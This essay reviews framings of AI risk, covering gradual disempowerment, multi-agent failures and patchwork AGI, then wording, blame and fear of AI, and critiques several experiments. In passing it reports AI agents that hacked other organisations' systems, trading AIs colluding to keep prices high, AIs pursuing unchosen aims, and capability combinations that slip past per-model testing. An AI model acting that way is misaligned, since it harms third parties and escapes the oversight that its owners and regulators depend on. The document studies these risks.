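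States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this lets them listen to their citizens less. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits and used machines as police would be in a similar position, and could stop protests before they grew. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil and still is one, so strong institutions may survive a change in the source of government revenue.

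These loops also reinforce one another. If the state replaces lost wages with a regular payment, it relieves the immediate poverty, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it and have little to bargain with if it cuts the payment. Meanwhile, companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising for more automation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the institutions people would use to stop this process are being weakened at the same time, which is their answer to the objection that people would notice and stop it.

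Chin drew the economic part as a causal chain in which capable AI is widely used, people lose their jobs, and they can't afford basic needs. If that chain were the whole problem, a generous state payment would solve it. Gradual disempowerment is harder to fix because changes in the economy also affect the state, but that link is harder to demonstrate.

### Failures between agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) looks at smaller interactions, which researchers can simulate and test. It sorts failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

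| Failure | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Two battery controllers both try to prevent a blackout, but each saves its charge because it expects the other to step in |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Two cities' systems hoard reserve power against each other until the shared grid fails |
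| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want competition | Two firms' trading programs learn to keep electricity prices high |

The blackout in which three companies' systems used up a grid's reserve would probably count as conflict, because each system served a different owner.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make such failures more likely. They include private information, feedback between systems that adapt to one another, and difficulty making credible promises. Another is *emergent agency*, where a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has.

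The patchwork AGI hypothesis is the most far-reaching version of the idea of emergent agency. It holds that general ability may first appear in a group of narrower agents. Suppose one agent can find flaws in software, another can write programs and a third can rent servers. A lab that tests them separately might find all three harmless, even though together they could carry out a cyberattack. Drexler also expected general ability to be spread over many services, but he imagined developers combining them deliberately. In a patchwork, the combination may become general without anyone noticing. The hypothesis becomes less likely as single models grow more general. Even so, testing models one at a time will miss what they can do only together.

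### What these writers say about neglect

Nearly all of these writers say that their subject gets too little attention, but they describe different kinds of neglect. Critch complained in 2021 about technical research on existential risk, saying that many AI researchers were studying interactions among agents but few of them worried about extinction. Kasirzadeh says that the philosophical literature has not adequately represented or defended the accumulative view, but acknowledges that a growing number of scholars look beyond decisive scenarios. According to Kulveit and colleagues, misuse and sudden takeover have motivated most work on existential risk from AI. Supporters of the patchwork hypothesis say it has received far less attention than the idea of one monolithic AGI.

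Hammond and colleagues make the broadest claim, that multi-agent risks have been "systematically underappreciated and understudied". They give two fairly good reasons for this neglect. Groups of advanced agents were still rare when they wrote, and researchers had not yet made even a single agent safe.

All of these people are arguing that their own topic is important, so their claims need checking. Counting papers could help, but each claim needs a different count. A large literature on trading algorithms, for instance, would be weak evidence of whether philosophers neglect accumulative risk. Giving the scenarios little attention would also be reasonable if they were implausible.

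### Objections

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks the gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described, and examines those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička credits both with taking economics, politics and culture seriously, but finds the people in their scenarios too passive. All the feedback in these scenarios makes matters worse, whereas people in real societies also resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023.

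Jedlička adds that people may react before advanced AI arrives. The expectation of it could set off a *social singularity*, a social upheaval strong enough to redirect AI's development. If many people believed a prediction of disempowerment, their reaction could keep it from coming true. Outcomes would also differ between countries, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's government controls its companies more tightly. A loss of human influence might therefore be neither global nor permanent.

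The charge of passivity is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolution and explain why an automated police force might defeat it. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, and in one version of Critch's story governments can't shut the companies down without a civil war. These writers expect people to resist but think they will fail. Jedlička is right that they mostly assert this, without saying when people would resist or how strongly.

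The historical evidence is inconclusive on whether resistance would work. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen whoever it was aimed at. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and automation removes that need. People therefore have the most leverage early on, before much of the harm is visible. But many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the weavers did. Jedlička also allows that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted it.

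Another complaint is that the accounts are too vague to test. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that the accumulative model is too complex to be useful by arguing that complexity is an advantage, because it reflects how societies work and shows what to monitor. That reply isn't enough, because a scenario with many interacting parts can fit almost any outcome. Kulveit and colleagues give a better answer by proposing things to measure: labour's share of GDP, AI's share, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. If labour's share stayed near 60% while AI took over a large part of the work, their account of the economy would be hard to defend.

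Another objection is that some of these scenarios assume people have already solved the hardest problem, which is making a powerful AI do what its owner wants. If nobody can do that, a takeover may come long before institutions have time to decay. On this view, researchers should work on aligning single systems first. The objection applies to gradual disempowerment and to the ten firms, but not to Christiano's account, which starts from a failure of alignment. Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each system would not be enough. Even if they are right, it could still be the more urgent task.

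A stronger reply is that alignment comes in degrees. Companies already rely on AI that follows instructions most of the time. That level of reliability may be enough to replace a great many workers and managers but not nearly enough to make a superintelligence safe, so both dangers could grow together.

### Policies that follow from this picture

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The narrower problems have more obvious remedies. Each of the ten firms automates because it bears only a tenth of the harm it causes, so one remedy is to make it pay for the rest. If a firm had to compensate the other nine, it would gain 2 from automating and pay 9, so it would not automate. Any charge above 2 would be enough to deter it.

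Liability law would have to spread responsibility across several parties for this to work. A rule that held only the main contributor liable would not apply to any of the ten firms. Hammond and colleagues list liability for multi-agent harms among the questions for governments, together with infrastructure for AI agents, such as identifiers that link each agent to the person or company answerable for it. Without identifiers, a court could have trouble finding out whose agents had interacted, let alone how to divide the damages.

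Regulators could also set rules for the markets where agents meet. Supporters of the patchwork hypothesis propose "sandbox economies", either sealed off from the real economy or partly open to it, where agents would trade under human oversight, with audits and reputation records. Hammond and colleagues suggest learning from financial regulation. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices fall too fast, whichever program started the fall. Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

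Competition policy is harder to apply. In the Production Web story, cheap goods protect the companies from antitrust action, because authorities judge a company mainly by whether consumers are worse off. A broader test might consider how much people depend on the company. But breaking up a large company could increase the competitive pressure that drives companies to automate. And if ten rival firms agreed not to automate, the authorities might well treat them as a cartel.

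States face the same problem. In one version of Critch's story, countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries fall behind. Suppose the ten firms are ten countries, and four agree to hold back while the other six go ahead. Each of the four ends at −6, which is better than the −7 it would get if all ten went ahead, so an agreement can be worthwhile even if some countries don't join. But the six outsiders end at −3, and any member that left would gain 2. To last, the agreement would need a penalty for leaving that is larger than 2, such as tariffs.

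## The case for naming companies rather than machines, and the experiments on blame

Fines, damages and tariffs fall on firms and states, because an AI has no money to pay them. Some critics would name those firms and states in the description of the danger itself. They object to both "one AI" and "many AIs" because each phrase makes machines the actors and can hide the people who build, deploy and profit from the systems.

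### What machine-centred wording leaves out

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) applies this objection to law and policy. Anthropomorphic terms, such as "decides" or "wants", describe a machine as if it were human. "The AI refused the loan" combines two events, since a program produced a score and a bank chose to act on it. People also chose the training data, the program's objective and the score an applicant needs. Brookings would reserve "decide" for the person or institution whose act has legal or material effects. Instead of saying "AI verifies identity", a law would name the contractor that runs the face-matching program, the developer that trained it and the threshold for a match.

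Either version of the blackout could be rewritten this way. In the first, a utility gave software the power to disconnect two million people, and the software's supplier sold it without a working override. In the second, three companies connected their programs to the same grid, and none of them checked how the programs would interact. These versions are more useful to a court, but they also add facts (a missing override, a missing check), so a reader who blames the companies more may be responding to the negligence rather than the grammar.

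Companies have a commercial reason to name the machine instead, since products described as "intelligent" and "autonomous" sell. Brookings adds that "the system decided" makes responsibility seem less clear than "the company deployed a model with known limitations".

*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit against the US insurer UnitedHealth. Patients' families claim that an algorithm called nH Predict systematically denied care that doctors had approved. They allege that the company knew of a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. "The algorithm denied care" would leave out what the company allegedly knew and expected, which is what a court most needs to examine. But UnitedHealth, which denies wrongdoing, hasn't blamed the algorithm. It says that human reviewers made every coverage decision and used the algorithm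 only as a guide.

Killoran and Park agree that blaming an AI can shield executives and engineers, but they don't want people to stop doing it. They think each complaint indicates what went wrong, and that an investigator can follow it back to the people responsible. "I don't know how it works" points to a lack of transparency, "I couldn't change what it decided" to a loss of human control, and "it should never allow that" to a broken moral norm. They propose this in an opinion article, and nobody has yet shown that sorting complaints this way leads to better investigations.

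The 55 analogies LawAI collected include some that suit each of the three positions. "God-like AI" and "alien" suggest a single agent. "Complex adaptive system" and "driver of structural incentive shifts" suggest a distributed danger. "Hidden human labor" and "tool of power concentration or control" draw attention to people. Calling AI a "product" leads back to a company and brings in product-safety law, but LawAI warns that this may miss risks that arise during development and harms to people's rights that don't look like consumer harms.

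Lawyers already argue over such comparisons. Artists suing the makers of image generators called the programs "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work, which makes the companies look like copiers. Others replied that a generator is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which suggests that training it is legal. LawAI thinks an analogy can't be simply wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems too generous here, since whether a model stores copies is a factual question.

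### Why "the company did it" can also mislead

Brookings says that AI systems have no intent and that people choose their objectives. This fits a face-matching program better than an AI agent that works out its own steps. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other organisations' systems that year. If a system does something nobody at the company asked for, "the company broke in" suggests that someone there gave an order. Readers may then look for a guilty employee and overlook the technical question of why the system did it and whether it will do it again. The word "rogue" has the opposite problem, because it suggests that the company had no part in it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect AIs to develop aims that nobody chose, would say that naming only the company omits the danger.

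It may also be unclear which company to name. One firm builds a model, another integrates it into a service, and a third may add further processing before a customer uses it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the customer may not know about a risk. The suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not know that they have created a risk, or the risk may appear only in use, when several suppliers' technologies interact. The paper recommends allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. By those criteria, each of the three companies in the second blackout would probably be partly responsible, and it would be wrong to blame any one of them alone.

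None of this excuses the companies. People can be responsible for things they didn't intend. Pet owners, for example, pay for damage they neither controlled nor foresaw, such as a dog bite. *Diffused responsibility*, a paper on AI in medicine, reports that some scholars use this example to deny that AI creates a *responsibility gap*, a situation in which nobody has enough control over a system to answer for what it does.

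The accountability position is therefore strongest as a demand to name the companies as well as the machine. "A trading program that one firm built and another connected to the grid bought up the reserve, which neither firm had tested for" describes what the software did and who could have prevented it. That sentence is too long for a headline, which matters if most people read only the headline.

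### Does wording move blame?

Advocates of naming companies also make the factual claim that people hold companies less responsible when a text makes the AI the actor. Research on accidents gives some reason to expect this. Psychologists Fausey and Boroditsky had people read that a woman "toppled the candle" or that "the candle toppled" as she reached for a napkin. Those who read the first version blamed her more and said she should pay more of the bill for the damage. Another team later replicated the result.

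Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested the claim for AI. They recruited 157 students at the University of South Carolina and kept the 122 who finished and remembered the story they had read. In the story, a medical chatbot called "Dr. A.I." recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold, several people end up in hospital, and one dies. The 57 students in the agent condition read that Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice and "made an error". The 65 in the instrument condition read that a company called Health A.I. created the chatbot, that the chatbot "was designed to provide" good advice, and that a dangerous recommendation "was generated by" it. Everyone then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100, and rated their own experience with AI.

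Petersen and Almor report that students held the company less responsible in the agent version (*z* = −2.01, *p* = 0.036). The *z* value is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and *p* is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the wording made no difference. They conclude that describing AI as an agent can lead even experienced people to hold companies less responsible.

The raw averages differed in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Students gave the company an average of 72.1 in the agent version and 69.3 in the instrument version, a *d* of about 0.12. Petersen and Almor caution that averages are not very informative here, because many students answered exactly 0, 50 or 100. But the median was also slightly higher in the agent version (72 against 71), and the most common answer was 100 in the agent version and 50 in the instrument version. The average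 for the AI was almost the same in both, at 49.9 and 49.1.

A fitted model's estimates can differ from the raw averages even when there is no mistake. This model includes an *interaction*, meaning that the estimated effect of wording can vary with a student's experience with AI. Its "main effect" is the estimated effect at one particular level of experience, which can differ from the average effect across all students.

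Petersen and Almor seem to have misinterpreted the results, though. They say that the agent wording reduced the company's responsibility and did so more strongly among experienced students. Those two claims can't both be right, because the main effect is negative (*z* = −2.01) and the interaction is positive (*z* = 2.42). Opposite signs mean that the effect shrinks as experience rises, and may eventually reverse.

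The results all fit together if the model measures the change from the agent version to the instrument version, as the paper's description of the results for the AI implies. On that reading, inexperienced students held the company *more* responsible when the AI was the agent, and experienced students held it less responsible. Most of the students were inexperienced (the median was 10 out of 100), so this would also explain the raw averages. The paper also makes a smaller error, since a *z* of −2.01 corresponds to a *p* of about 0.044, not 0.036.

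So the study gives very little support to the claim that agent wording protects companies in general. It may protect them among people who know AI fairly well, but the evidence for this is an interaction in a sample of 122 students, few of whom knew AI well. Both versions also ended with the families preparing to sue Health A.I., which may have reminded everyone whom to hold responsible and hidden a real effect.

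#### Giving the AI a personality

A stronger manipulation produced similarly uncertain results. In two experiments, Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, described an AI with a name and hobbies to some readers and a plain algorithm to others. Readers blamed the AI with a name and hobbies more both times, but the effect on blame for the company depended on how Joo asked the question.

When 163 people rated each party separately on a 7-point scale, the company scored slightly higher if the AI had a personality (6.04 against 5.63), though this could easily be chance. When 101 other people had to divide 100% of the responsibility, the company's share was lower if the AI had a personality (23.2% against 29.5%). Joo reports *p* = 0.045 for this, using a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.09. If shares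 must add up to 100%, any extra blame for the AI must reduce another party's share, so a study that uses this format can show an AI "taking" blame from a company even if people are no less angry with the company.

### Whom people blame when the facts change

Facts about who chose what have much clearer effects than wording does. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with about 690 people in the UK and the US. All of them concern an AI or a person who hacks hundreds of bank accounts. In the basic story, a user called Henry Brown asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI chooses hacking as the way to do it. Participants rated each party's causal role and blame from 0 to 100, among other things. The average blame ratings were:

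| What happens in the story | AI | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hack | 47 | 87 | not mentioned |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 74 | 50 | not mentioned |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 73 | 49 | not mentioned |
| The user orders the hack; the developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 49 | 88 | 78 |
| The AI chooses to hack; the developer had skipped proper tests | 68 | 36 | 82 |

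Causal ratings followed the same pattern. When the user ordered the hack, people rated the user as more of a cause than the AI (82 against 62), and when the AI chose to hack, they rated the AI higher (80 against 51). Whether the AI also set its own goal made almost no difference. That is surprising if people fear machines with their own aims, because the AI that set its own goal hacked the banks to gain influence over society.

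People blamed a human more than an AI for doing the same thing. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI asked for money and Brown chose to hack, Brown's blame rating was 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made that choice.

The ratings of the developer matter most for the accountability position. When the story included a careless developer, people blamed the developer more than the AI, even though the AI had chosen the crime. Ratings of the AI hardly changed, while blame for the user fell from 50 to 36. So people can hold a machine and a company responsible at the same time, and treating the AI as an actor needn't protect its maker from blame. But the story told people what the developer had done wrong. A news report that never mentions the developer leaves this out, and that omission may matter more than whether the report says the AI "decided" or "generated" something.

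#### Where the machine's share goes

Courts can't assign fault to an AI, so jurors who blame one must reassign its share. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for accidents such as a chatbot leaking a manuscript or deleting a firm's files. Of the jurors in the analysis, 36% gave the AI some fault at least once. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting files and saw no reason to blame its maker separately.

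The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. One juror had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company running the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell, and in many courts the victim would have lost a quarter of the compensation.

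This juror was not typical. When the AI was taken off the list, some of its share went to the user or the victim in 73% of the judgements that had blamed it. Much of that is arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. Allowing for this, the user or victim gained extra fault in 27%. No comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some of these changes may be people answering a little differently the second time. The experiment didn't vary the wording either. Still, the results show that blame for a machine doesn't automatically pass to the company behind it.

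The law can reduce the problem without changing how people talk about AI. Nguyen and colleagues note that the EU applies strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, so a victim does not have to prove that the company was negligent.

### Does responsibility thin out when more parties share it?

*Diffusion of responsibility* is the principle that a person's responsibility decreases as more people share it. According to *Finding fault*, a study of how people blame members of a losing team, the principle holds regardless of who caused what. It can describe how people judge their own acts, since they tend to feel less responsible in a group than alone, and how onlookers judge others. If it applied to AI, managers at ten automating firms might each feel a tenth as guilty, and the public might blame each firm a tenth as much.

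Onlookers may also blame each member of a group less because the whole group's failure suggests that the task was hard. *Finding fault* points out that people incur less blame for failing at hard tasks. So if the public blamed three companies only mildly after their systems all failed together, that alone would not prove diffusion.

No experiment on blame varies the number of AIs either, and none appears to vary the number of companies. The closest is Carro and Lagnado's last study, which split the hacking AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose to hack, people rated the planner's blame at 70 and the tool's at 79, compared with 74 for the undivided AI, so each part got about as much blame as the whole. But the user's blame fell from 50 to 28.

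That fall is hard to interpret, because the two figures come from separate experiments. The later experiment's participants were about eight years older on average, and its story left out a paragraph about Brown wanting the money for a political campaign. In Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, which also had no such paragraph, the user's blame was 45, so the fall may be a little smaller than it looks. They also report that splitting the AI reduced its causal rating from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the planner's rating alone, and the average of the two parts is 73.5. Both parts belonged to one AI, so the experiment did not test several AIs from several companies.

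Other experiments vary who shares the responsibility but not how many share it. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, had about 1,800 people judge mistakes by two-member teams at a bank, such as unfairly rejecting loan applicants. People held the human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person (*d* from 0.24 to 0.71), even when they imagined being that human. The AI seemed less free to choose, so people assigned it less of the responsibility than they assigned a human teammate.

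Delegating the whole task to a machine had the opposite effect. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) ran a laboratory experiment with real money in which participants could delegate a puzzle task that determined someone else's pay. The affected people could then reduce the delegator's earnings. They punished a delegator less when a machine had failed than when a person had, although the machine was programmed to perform as well as the people in the room. The two results are compatible if people expect a teammate to supervise an AI but think a delegator can't control one. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied humans and machines that act independently, and found that more blame for either one meant less for the other.

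There is some evidence that people shift blame between a person and an AI, but none that adding more AIs dilutes the blame. These experiments also don't show how people divide blame among several companies. Research on online platforms suggests that it might fall mainly on one of them. Fu, Bai and Gu (2026) analysed 24,183 consumer complaints and ran four experiments on failures that involved both a platform and a separate service provider. Consumers often held the platform responsible even though the provider had caused the failure. After the second blackout, customers might blame the utility, whose name is on their bills, even if the battery firm's program had used up most of the reserve.

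## What psychology says about single and diffuse threats

What frightens people about a blackout is a separate question from whom they would blame for it. The number of AIs in the story could affect fear in several ways. A single AI gives readers a villain, but also something they could switch off. A thousand AIs sound more powerful than one, but three uncoordinated programs may just sound like bad luck. Psychologists have tested related ideas, mostly on subjects other than AI, with mixed results.

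### Enemies can be reassuring

In 1969 the anthropologist Ernest Becker suggested that a powerful enemy can make people less anxious, because it gives their fears a definite object. Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild (2010) developed this idea in *An Existential Function of Enemyship*, claiming that people exaggerate an enemy's influence when they feel they are losing control. An enemy, unlike random misfortune, can be understood and perhaps beaten.

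They tested the claim in four studies. In the first, people who generally felt little control over their lives attributed more influence to a personal enemy after a reminder of outside hazards. The second, described in Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy*, took place during the 2008 US presidential campaign. Half of a group of University of Kansas students considered how much control they had over serious matters, such as catching a disease, while the rest considered trivial ones, such as how much television they watched. Those who had thought about serious matters believed more strongly that their political opponents were tampering with voting machines to steal the election. In the third study, students who read that the government was failing to cope with recession and crime were more likely to see an enemy behind bad events in their own lives.

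In the fourth study, the most relevant here, people who felt a loss of control saw outside dangers as smaller and felt more in control after thinking about an enemy of uncertain power. So this research doesn't simply predict that people fear a focused enemy more than a diffuse danger. A single hostile AI might seem very powerful and still leave readers less anxious about everything else. The one-agent story could then rank first in a survey about how dangerous the AI is and last in one about how worried people are about the future.

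The theory also requires an identifiable enemy, but not a single agent. The enemy in the election study was a conspiracy, which takes several people. Three companies' systems could therefore fill the same role as one rogue controller if they secretly colluded, but not if they had no plan, though readers might then supply a culprit themselves. In *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating*, Rothschild, Landau and colleagues argue that people blame a target excessively for two reasons: to feel less guilty, and to get a clear explanation for something that otherwise seems inexplicable. They found support in three studies of environmental damage and climate change, which are also harms with many contributors.

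It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI. The enemies in the election study were human, and an enemy is presumably comforting partly because one might defeat it, which is not true of a superintelligence that always wins. A story about AI would also have to both threaten the reader's sense of control and supply the enemy. Anger may matter as well as fear. Motro and Sullivan, in *Could two negative emotions be a positive?*, propose that anger at an enemy changes how an anxiety-inducing threat affects people's sense of control, so an experiment that measured only worry could miss part of the reaction.

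A failed replication also gives reason to doubt the underlying theory. An influential earlier experiment had reported that people believe more strongly in a controlling God after their sense of control is threatened. When other researchers repeated it with 829 people in the Netherlands and the US, they found no such effect. The enemy studies rest on a similar idea, though this result doesn't refute them.

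### Groups that seem like one thing

Psychologists use the term *entitativity* for how much people perceive a collection as one unit. A marching band has more of it than a bus queue. Robots seem more like a unit if they share a shape or colour, or move in time together.

Fraune, Nishiwaki and colleagues (2017), in *Threatening Flocks and Mindful Snowflakes*, studied how people in the US and Japan reacted to single robots, cohesive groups and diverse groups. People viewed the cohesive groups more negatively than single robots and found them more threatening than the diverse groups. If the same holds for software, a blackout in which a thousand copies of a model shut down a thousand substations together would frighten people more than one caused by the lone controller or by the three companies' programs.

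A writer could raise or lower entitativity without changing any facts. "A thousand copies of the same AI" sounds more like a unit than "software at a thousand sites", and "a swarm" sounds even more like one. But when people cooperate with robots, they tend to view a more unified group more favourably, so cohesion doesn't always make a group seem threatening. The effect presumably depends on whose side the group seems to be on.

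Entitativity, the degree to which a group seems like a unit, can also affect whether readers attribute a mind to the group or to its members. Morewedge, Chandler and colleagues found in *Lost in the crowd* that people attribute less mind to individual members of groups high in entitativity. Cohesion and joint action make people attribute more mind to the group. A text about a thousand coordinated AIs might therefore lead readers to worry about one large mind, as "AI 2027" does with Agent-4.

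This evidence applies only indirectly to AI risk because Fraune and colleagues studied robots, which people can see. A reader can't see a language model's colour or watch it move in step with another. Words such as "copies" and "network" would have to replace these visual cues, and they may be less effective.

### One AI's misconduct and the reputation of all

Readers may also treat all AIs as much the same. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested for *moral spillover*, where people's moral judgement of one individual changes their judgement of others. In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installs malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and its coworkers get into trouble. In the other, it installs ordinary software for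 its work.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely such assistants in general were to do various bad things. The misconduct raised the average rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbot assistants and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human ones. The rise was somewhat larger for chatbots, but that difference could be due to chance.

A second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about AIs and humans in general. This time the results diverged:

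| Ezal is | Group rated | Ezal behaves normally | Ezal misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI | AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| A human | Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

The effect on ratings of AIs in general was a *d* of about 0.8, which means that a random person who read about the misbehaving AI had about a 72% chance of rating AIs in general worse than a random person who read about the well-behaved one. One human's misconduct made almost no difference to people's view of humanity.

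Manoli and colleagues found that one AI's wrongdoing changed people's opinion of AIs more than one human's wrongdoing changed their opinion of humans. They conclude that people judge AIs more harshly, which is inaccurate because even those who had read about the misbehaving AI thought AIs in general less likely to act badly than humans (3.61 against at least 4.05). People had started with a high opinion of AIs and a low one of humans.

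One explanation is that people see AIs as more alike than humans are. Manoli and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. Their second experiment differed from the first in three ways, so it can't show why the spillover between humans disappeared. They do cite earlier support from Longoni and colleagues, who found in 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people that one algorithm's mistake in a government welfare programme damaged confidence in similar algorithms more than one official's mistake damaged confidence in other officials. The participants also saw algorithms as more alike than people are.

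If readers generalise this way, the one-agent version of the blackout story would also make them distrust the battery firm's AI and the car-charging network's AI, although neither appears in it. The two framings might then have similar effects on people's view of AI as a whole. The finding about generalising is the most directly relevant of these, because the experiments were about AI and the effect was large.

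Manoli and colleagues asked how AIs were likely to behave, so their findings don't show that a story about many AIs reads like a story about one. People who expect the same behaviour from every AI could still fear a thousand of them more than one, or want different laws to deal with them.

### Beasts, viruses and policy

The best-known evidence that a description can change which policies people want is an experiment in *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) that compared crime to a "beast" or a "virus". Thibodeau and Boroditsky first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal beast or a literal virus in a city. For the beast, everyone wanted to hunt it down and cage or kill it, and for the virus, to find the source and stop the spread. The parallel with AI risk is fairly close, since one AI can be hunted down, while a failure spread over many systems has to be prevented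 at its source.

In one experiment, 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. It described crime as either a wild beast preying on the city or a virus infecting it, and both versions then gave the same statistics. Of those who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest mostly proposed social reform. Only 3% cited the metaphor as what had influenced them, while most cited the statistics.

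In later experiments in the paper, changing the single word "beast" to "virus" was enough to produce the effect. Having people think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a neutral text had no effect, so the word had to describe the crime. When the metaphor opened the text, 40% of "beast" readers and 22% of "virus" readers chose to investigate policing or punishment. The metaphor made no detectable difference when it came at the end. It seems to affect how people interpret what they read next. For the same reason, mentioning the number of AIs only in the last line of a text on AI risk might have little effect.

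#### The replications

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the US, that added a version calling crime a "problem" to the "beast" and "virus" versions. The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of them. In the largest, with 1,026 people, participants' top two choices included an average of 1.05 enforcement measures for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

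Reading any version did seem to make a difference. In the first American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards. Some of that rise may be a sensible response to a change in the question, which was about large cities in general beforehand and about crime-ridden Addison afterwards. Still, reading any story about an AI blackout might shift opinion more than changing the number of AIs in it does.

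Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that Steen and colleagues had misclassified neighbourhood watch programmes, one of the five policies on offer. People rated these programmes closer to enforcement in 2011, but a new sample rated them closer to reform in 2014. Under the old classification, "virus" readers appeared more inclined to enforcement than "beast" readers in a model of both teams' recent data. Under the new one, 34.0% of "beast" readers and 29.6% of "virus" readers chose enforcement.

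That second result is weaker than it sounds, because a gap of 4.4 points among 876 people could easily be chance (*p* is about 0.16). Thibodeau and Boroditsky report a significant effect from a model that lets the metaphor affect men and women differently, but the significant figure is the estimate for women, and the estimate for men is almost exactly zero. "Virus" readers were clearly more likely than "beast" readers to choose the neighbourhood watch option itself (32% against 20%).

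Their other new experiment is more convincing because it left that option out and asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. Among "beast" readers, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of "virus" readers (*p* = 0.039). That 7.6-point gap is less than half of the original 18 points, and about a third of the gap between Republicans and Democrats in the same experiment. In 2011 the metaphor had appeared to matter more than party.

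A German replication also gave ambiguous results. In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) analysed written proposals from 115 people and found an effect in the expected direction (*p* = 0.034, one-tailed). But that analysis excluded the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally, and the effect was no longer significant when they were included. Together, the studies suggest that the metaphor has a small effect on policy preferences, and only under some conditions.

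Even if the effect were reliable, the number of threats would not be its cause, because Addison has the same criminals in both versions. The beast is a single animal, but it is also alive, hostile and visible, and those traits could explain the effect instead.

#### Metaphors for systems

A later paper, *Systemic Metaphors Promote Systems Thinking* (Thibodeau, Winneg and colleagues, 2015), tested whether some metaphors lead people to think in terms of systems. In the first experiment, 89% of those who compared two metaphors for crime thought "virus" put it in a broader context than "broken bone" did. In the second, some people read that crime was a virus and income inequality a failing organ, while others read that crime was a broken bone and income inequality a blemish. The first group did better on later tasks that measured attention to relationships and indirect effects. In one task, people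 judged how responsible a driver was for the consequences of a crash, including another accident further back in the traffic.

This result bears on the worry that describing many systems dilutes blame. A reader who thinks about indirect effects might hold the battery firm more responsible for a blackout it only helped to cause. But the people who read the systemic metaphors also considered systemic policies, such as education reform, and Thibodeau and colleagues acknowledge that the policies, rather than the metaphors, could have produced the result. Thinking about systems also does not necessarily mean worrying about them.

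### Three versions of the blackout

These strands of research lead to different predictions about the blackout. The many-systems story has two versions, one in which the AIs act together and one in which they act separately. The predictions are extrapolations, since none of the researchers studied a case like this.

| Research on | One AI | Many AIs acting together | Many AIs acting separately |
|---|---|---|---|
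| Enemies | Looks powerful, but makes the wider world feel more controllable | Much the same as one AI | Most unsettling, and readers look for a culprit |
| Robot groups | Viewed less negatively than a cohesive group | Most threatening | Less threatening than a cohesive group |
| Moral spillover | Lowers people's opinion of all AIs | Similar | Similar |
| Crime metaphors | Readers want to catch it and shut it down | Unclear | Readers want to deal with the causes |

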